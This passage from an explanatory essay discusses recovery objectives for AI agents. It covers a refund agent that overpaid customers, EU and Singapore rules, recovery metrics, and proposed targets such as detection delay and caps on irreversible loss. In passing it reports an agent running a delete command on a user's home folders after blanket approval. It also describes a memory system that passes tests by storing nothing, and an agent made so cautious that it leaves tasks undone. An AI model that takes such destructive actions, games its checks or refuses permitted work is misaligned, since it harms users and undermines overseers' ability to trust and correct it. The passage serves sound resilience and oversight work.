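One of the few published figures comes from a disaster recovery test that Knight ran with artificial data over a weekend in October 2011. When the market opened on Monday, one trading desk's system was still using those data and offered real trades at prices based on them. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted that one system, but the SEC found that it never asked more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, which they failed to do ten months later. Anyone who plants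 a false rule in a copy of an agent should likewise confirm afterwards that neither the rule nor the test transcripts have reached the live agent.

### What the law requires

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). It covers banks, payment institutions, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains. It would cover an EU bank or payment company that the refund shop uses, but not the shop itself. The rules cover computer systems in general, so a bank can't avoid them by using an agent for the work.

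Firms set their own recovery time and recovery point objectives, but must consider how critical each function is and how a failure would affect the market. A recital in Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022) adds that resuming work must not endanger the integrity of data. This requirement is a good reason not to restart a faulty agent just to meet a recovery time objective.

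DORA's article on backup and restoration requires data to be complete and consistent between systems, but it doesn't mention reversing a wrong payment or correcting a misleading message. Records of a mistake can meet both requirements. If the agent pays $65 instead of $25, the firm's ledger and the bank's statement both show $65. Contracts and other laws, such as those on payments and consumer rights, determine who has to correct the mistake.

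The EU's AI Act deals more directly with faulty AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent probably isn't one. Three of the Act's articles matter most here:

- *Article 14, on human oversight:* the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", in the words reproduced by humanoversaight's *Article 14*.
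- *Article 15, on robustness:* a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- *Article 20, on corrective action:* a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment signed in July 2026, also published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

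Like DORA, these articles provide little guidance on effects that have already left the system. Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state" for an agent that has charged a customer but not yet placed the order. Halting the agent immediately leaves the customer charged for goods that were never ordered, while letting it finish means relying on a faulty agent for another step. Article 20 covers what the provider must do with the system, so a provider could disable a faulty agent within minutes and leave all its wrong decisions in place.

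Under the Act's reporting rules, a provider must inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. Halting the agent and copying its state fit this rule better than immediately rewriting its instructions or wiping its memory.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to issue guidance specifically for agents. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others.

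The framework starts before deployment, with assessing and limiting the risks, and it treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in that assessment. It therefore comes closer to addressing external effects than either EU law does. An organisation that follows it would consider the risk of wrong refunds before giving an agent access to payments, but would still have to decide who contacts the customers afterwards.

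Singapore's IMDA updated its governance framework for agentic AI on 20 May 2026, adding case studies and advice on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and it can delay the decision to stop an agent. A clerk who has watched an agent issue thousands of correct refunds may assume that a strange one has a good explanation.

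## What should recovery objectives for agents include?

The refund shop met both of the classic recovery objectives but still overpaid its customers by $2,400. To help in a case like this, an objective would have to limit something else, such as how long an agent can make mistakes before anyone notices.

Researchers and companies have begun to propose recovery objectives for agents but don't yet agree on them. The NIST and ISO definitions of the recovery time objective (RTO) and recovery point objective (RPO) cover systems in general. In their survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found no work that quantified either objective and no agreed definition of a recovered agent.

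### When has an agent recovered?

*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the strictest definition of recovery. It counts a state as recovered only if the same later actions would have the same outcomes as from the intended state. This is stricter than comparing how two screens look, because a web form can look restored while a hidden setting from the failed attempt still changes what the "submit" button does. The agents in the study rarely tried to recover without help and were poor at it when they did.

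The refund shop can't meet this definition. Even if it restored all its own systems to 09:00, the payment company would still have a record of 600 refunds, and requesting one of them again would have a different outcome from the first request.

*AI Resilience Part 5*, an article from the backup vendor HYCU, argues that recovery should start from what ought to be true now. In its example, an agent wrongly downgrades a possible sale in a customer database, which changes the quarterly forecast and leads a planning system to reassign staff. By the time the sales team notices, an account executive has added notes from a customer meeting to the record. Restoring the old record may erase those notes, but correcting only that record leaves the forecast and the staffing plan wrong.

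Someone has to define the correct state before anyone can measure how far a company is from it. This is easy for refunds, where each customer should have received the price of the order, but harder for a sales forecast.

In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) recommend evaluating separately whether an agent resumed from an acceptable starting point. Suppose an agent resumes from a checkpoint saved before a customer withdrew permission to charge her card. The files are intact and the task finishes, but the agent should never have continued from that checkpoint. In tests with files, Zhang and Liu showed that restoration can be accurate and the task can succeed even when the rules forbid the starting point. They also recommend counting a refusal to continue automatically as a valid choice.

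### Measuring the time to recovery

Engineers have long measured the mean time to recovery of servers and networks. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts this measure to groups of agents whose reasoning has drifted away from the task. The recovery time for each incident is

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute.

Including detection time makes the measure more useful for agents, but the same paper also gives a formula that counts time only from when the system detects the fault, which would leave out the refund shop's six hours before detection. An organisation that adopts the measure should count from the first wrong action.

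Or tried the measure in 200 simulated runs, in which software retrieved news articles and treated a poor match as a fault. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds, and the system then ran for an average of 6.73 seconds before the next fault. Or concludes that recovery took up about 8% of the running time, but the figures imply a much larger share:

6.21 / (6.21 + 6.73) ≈ 48%.

The 8% is a different quantity, 1 − 6.21/6.73, which approaches 1 as recovery gets faster, so 0.08 is a poor result. We can learn little about real organisations from these times, because a simulated human approval took only about 12 seconds.

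Or also suggests reporting the median, since a few very long recoveries can distort the mean. But those long recoveries may matter most for an objective. The median could be ten minutes even if one recovery in 20 takes two days, so a company should report its slowest cases too.

Druva, which sells backup services, proposes that the RTO include the time staff need to become confident that a copy is clean. Strictly, the RTO already includes this time, because the service isn't working again until somebody has chosen a copy and restored it. The advice is still useful because a drill that starts with a known good copy leaves that time out.

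Druva also writes that if one credential can reach both the live data and the backups, the real RPO is zero. Zero is normally the best possible RPO, but Druva evidently means that there may be nothing left to restore. It recommends isolated backups that nobody can delete, which is sound advice, though Druva also sells them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the ordinary recovery time objective (RTO) for agents. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends automatic cutoffs and fallbacks that restore an agent's service within that time. Elsewhere, AWS describes using its own evaluation product to check that a recovered agent's outputs are as good as before the failure. That check would help the refund shop only if it compared the amounts paid with those from before 09:00.

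### What would have reduced the shop's loss?

A simple formula shows which objectives would have made a difference:

expected unrecovered loss = *a* × *e* × *D* × *u* × *c*.

Here *a* is the number of actions per hour, *e* the share that are wrong, *D* the detection delay in hours, *u* the share of errors that nobody can recover, and *c* the loss per error. Suppose that the shop can't recover 30% of its overpayments. The six-hour fault produced 60 wrong refunds, of which 18 remain unrecovered:

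100 × 0.1 × 6 × 0.3 × $40 = $720.

If staff had found the fault within one hour, the agent would have issued ten wrong refunds, and the shop would have failed to recover three of them, for a loss of $120. A shorter RTO would not have changed these figures, because the agent was running the whole time. It would only have shortened customers' wait after the shop switched the agent off.

A company can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. To cut the loss from $720 to $120 without finding the fault sooner, the shop would have to reduce the unrecoverable share from 30% to 5%, which seems much harder than adding an alarm.

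*D* should include the time it takes to stop the agent. If the shop needs half an hour after the alarm to find someone with permission to do that, the agent makes five more wrong refunds on average, and the shop loses another $60.

The formula treats *u* as fixed, but *u* often rises with the delay. If the shop can cancel refunds for two hours after issuing them, detecting the errors within one hour may let it cancel all ten and lose nothing. For an email that reveals a secret, *u* may be close to 1 from the first minute, and earlier detection helps only by preventing the next email. The formula also leaves out the staff time spent on recovery.

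### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

The loss formula covers one fault in a stream of similar actions. For a single long task, Wang and colleagues, who studied the 95 failed runs, offer a different model. They start with a familiar calculation that treats every error as final, although an agent may notice an error and correct it. In that calculation, if each step is correct with probability 0.99, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps.

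Their model therefore gives a run three states. A *clean* run contains no error, a *contaminated* run contains an error that hasn't yet caused irreversible failure, and a *failed* run can't recover. The table shows the probability of moving between states at each step.

| Current state | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
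| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In their illustration, *q* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.05. If the agent never recovers (*r* = 0), the chance that the run has not failed after 100 steps is about 0.1. If it recovers with a probability of 0.25 per step, the chance rises to about 0.6. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it recovers first with a probability of

*r* / (*r* + *b*) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 83%.

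In the same model, halving the error rate *q* to 0.015, with no recovery, raises survival at 100 steps to about 0.31. Keeping *q* at 0.03 and adding a recovery rate of only 0.05 has the same effect.

Wang and colleagues chose the values to illustrate the point and didn't measure them. Real probabilities also change during a run, because one error tends to make others more likely. And an agent can correct only errors that have been detected. Agents may miss a plausible wrong value, such as a $65 refund, more often than an explicit error. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

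In the model, a contaminated run also counts as surviving, even though the run may be doing harm. The refund agent would have been contaminated for six hours without counting as failed. A company therefore needs both a high recovery rate and a limit on the damage an agent can do before it recovers.

### Eight objectives

None of these proposals covers payments, memory and derived models together. The eight objectives below draw on the proposals and on the problems the refund shop ran into. No standard prescribes this set, and the targets in the table are invented.

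| Objective | Target for the refund shop | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum detection delay | One hour | The shop, which knows the correct amounts |
| Time to revoke authority | Ten minutes | The shop, if the payment company cancels credentials at once |
| Time to a complete list of external effects | Four hours | The shop and the payment company together |
| Share of effects with a tested compensation | All refunds, with 70% of overpaid money recovered | The shop, as far as customers cooperate |
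| Tolerated duplicates | No refunds, one email in 1,000 | The shop, if the receiving services recognise repeated requests |
| Cap on irreversible loss | $3,000 paid out per hour | The payment company or the bank |
| Memory cleaning | Every wrong note removed and 95% of correct notes kept, within a day | The shop, if its memory system records sources |
| Notice to users of derived models | One day | Whoever released the model |

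The shop can measure *detection delay* in a drill with a planted fault. After a real incident, it can use the logs to find when the first wrong action happened.

The *time to revoke authority* runs from the decision to stop the agent until none of its credentials work. Staff can measure it by repeatedly trying a harmless action with each credential until all of them fail. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even if the operator tries to revoke it, so the operator may need shorter-lived tokens to meet its target.

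A *list of external effects* is complete only when it matches outside records, such as the payment company's statement, so the time taken to produce it should be measured up to that point. Outsiders can help if they have a way to report errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving each action an identifier so that a customer can dispute it without access to the company's agent software.

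For *tested compensation*, the company first has to decide which effects it can reverse or offset. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for tools with effects such as sending content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in R4. Many agents will therefore never have a high share of recoverable effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that companies state openly when an action's effects can't be recovered from, and require more evidence and independent review before the agent takes that action.

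Waghmare and Sufi count a tool as exactly reversible only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or its user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sorting tools this way takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with the help of an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft classes, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo.

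A company therefore has to test its compensations, and the test should include changes other people make between the agent's action and the compensation. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, deleting a table an agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but it also erased a row someone else had added. The shop needs results from past requests to learn how many customers repay. Those results also supply *u* in the loss formula.

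The company should calculate this share by counting effects, not tools, because an agent might have a tested compensation for nine of its ten tools but use the tenth for most of its work.

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of *duplicates* while deliberately causing timeouts and restores. The count should come from the receiving service, not from the agent's report. A company can tolerate a few repeated reminder emails but will probably want no repeated payments.

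The *cap on irreversible loss* limits the worst case, and staff can check that it works by trying to exceed it on a test account. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce the cap. Knight Capital's account had a limit, but no such software enforced it.

An objective for memory cleaning needs at least two numbers: the share of wrong entries removed and the share of correct entries kept. PurgeBench's score includes both.

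The company that released a model can measure *notice to users of derived models* as the time from the model's withdrawal until each known user has received a warning. The company can warn only the users it has a record of, so this objective is much less realistic for weights that anyone can download.

### Can existing software meet these objectives?

Public evidence suggests that much of the work will fall to the companies that use agents. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 harnesses and similar systems in use and 12 research systems. The study found 128 public reports of somebody using a recovery feature in real work:

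| Feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used for recovery | 25 | 7 |
| All eight kinds of feature | 128 | 19 |

Of the other 109 reports, 54 described a partial recovery, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear. Many of the recovery features had worked as designed. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own changes, which they had not yet saved to the project's history. A user of another tool, Kilo Code, found that its undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those made by the agents it had delegated work to.

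These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issue trackers, where few people post when an undo works. Language models also did most of the classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

None of the logs failed outright, because a surviving record let somebody find and repair the damage. A company also needs logs to measure detection delay and list an agent's effects. By contrast, none of the 38 systems could compensate for an agent's external effects. Two could clean up when a later step failed, but only by removing their own records. A shop that wants tested compensations for refunds has to build them or find another supplier.

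Human approval had mixed results. Some people stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop, but one user chose "always allow" for a software installation and then watched the agent run a delete command on their home folders. Approval before an action does not replace a way to recover afterwards. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports the same conclusion from a study by theCUBE Research.

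### Would limited access make new objectives unnecessary?

For many agents with little access, an RTO and an RPO are nearly enough. An agent that only reads internal documents and drafts replies for a person to send has few external effects to list or compensate. Waghmare and Sufi classed 333 of the 536 tools as read-only. Limiting access also prevents harmful actions, which is easier than recovering from them. A narrower token would have saved PocketOS.

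The refund agent, however, had only the access its job required. Capping refunds at the order price would have stopped the overpayments, but not a refund of the correct amount to somebody who had returned nothing. Limits prevent only the errors that somebody anticipated, so the company still has to find the others.

Companies that sell recovery products naturally agree. Druva calls backups the last line of defence when access controls fail, and according to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, resilience must go beyond managing identities and monitoring activity. Druva's argument mostly supports isolated backups, which help a company meet its existing recovery point objective. The argument for new objectives is that backups can't repair some errors.

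The objectives should therefore depend on what the agent can do. If it has no lasting memory, it needs no target for memory cleanup. If nobody trains models on its transcripts, the last row of the table doesn't apply.

### Could a company meet them only on paper?

Long lists of targets can encourage people to fill in forms instead of preparing for faults. A company could record a "tested compensation" for every tool after one successful refund on a test account. It could also meet its target for duplicates by making the agent so cautious that it leaves half its tasks undone.

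Ding and colleagues encountered this problem when designing a test for agents' memory. They tested seven systems on nine kinds of disruption, such as a deletion request or a withdrawn permission. The test included 15 duties, such as recording that a deletion had happened, and 41 prohibitions, such as not revealing the deleted value. A system that stored nothing complied with all 41 prohibitions but fulfilled none of the duties. It passed 77 of the test's 92 checks, four more than a local installation of the memory product Mem0.

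They therefore report duties and prohibitions separately. Their software also determines each result from the system's final state, regardless of whether the system reports that it behaved correctly. The test was a small pilot, so it doesn't rank the products, but both precautions apply to recovery objectives. A company should report duplicates alongside the share of tasks completed, and someone other than the agent's developers should measure both.

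Testing more objectives needn't take more work, because one drill can cover several. In a drill with a planted refund rule, an observer can time detection and revocation, compare the list of effects with the known total, count duplicates after a restart, and inspect the agent's memory after the clean-up. If the company can't make time for this drill, adding more targets to its recovery plan will achieve little.

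### Harms too rare to average

The loss formula works for the refund agent because its errors were frequent and similar, but it works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose an agent has handled 10,000 tasks without revealing a customer's medical record. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If one disclosure would cost the company $1 million, the expected loss is between $0 and $300 per task. At 100 tasks an hour, that is $0 to $30,000 an hour, which is too wide a range to plan with.

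More data would narrow the range only slowly, and the average would still leave out important information. A loss that occurs once in 20 years and bankrupts a company isn't equivalent to small weekly losses with the same average. A sum of money also doesn't describe what a patient loses when a stranger reads their records.

For such harms, a cap is more useful than an expected value because the company can set one without knowing the probability of harm. It can limit how many medical records the agent can open in an hour, or prevent the agent from sending anything outside the company. Caps also block legitimate work. A refund limit of $3,000 an hour would delay many proper refunds in the week after Christmas, so the shop needs someone who can raise it.

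Caps on individual agents can also make the total possible loss look smaller than it is. If a retailer runs 50 refund agents, each with a cap of $3,000 an hour, a fault in the model they share could cost it $150,000 in the first hour. The retailer needs a separate limit on the agents' combined refunds.
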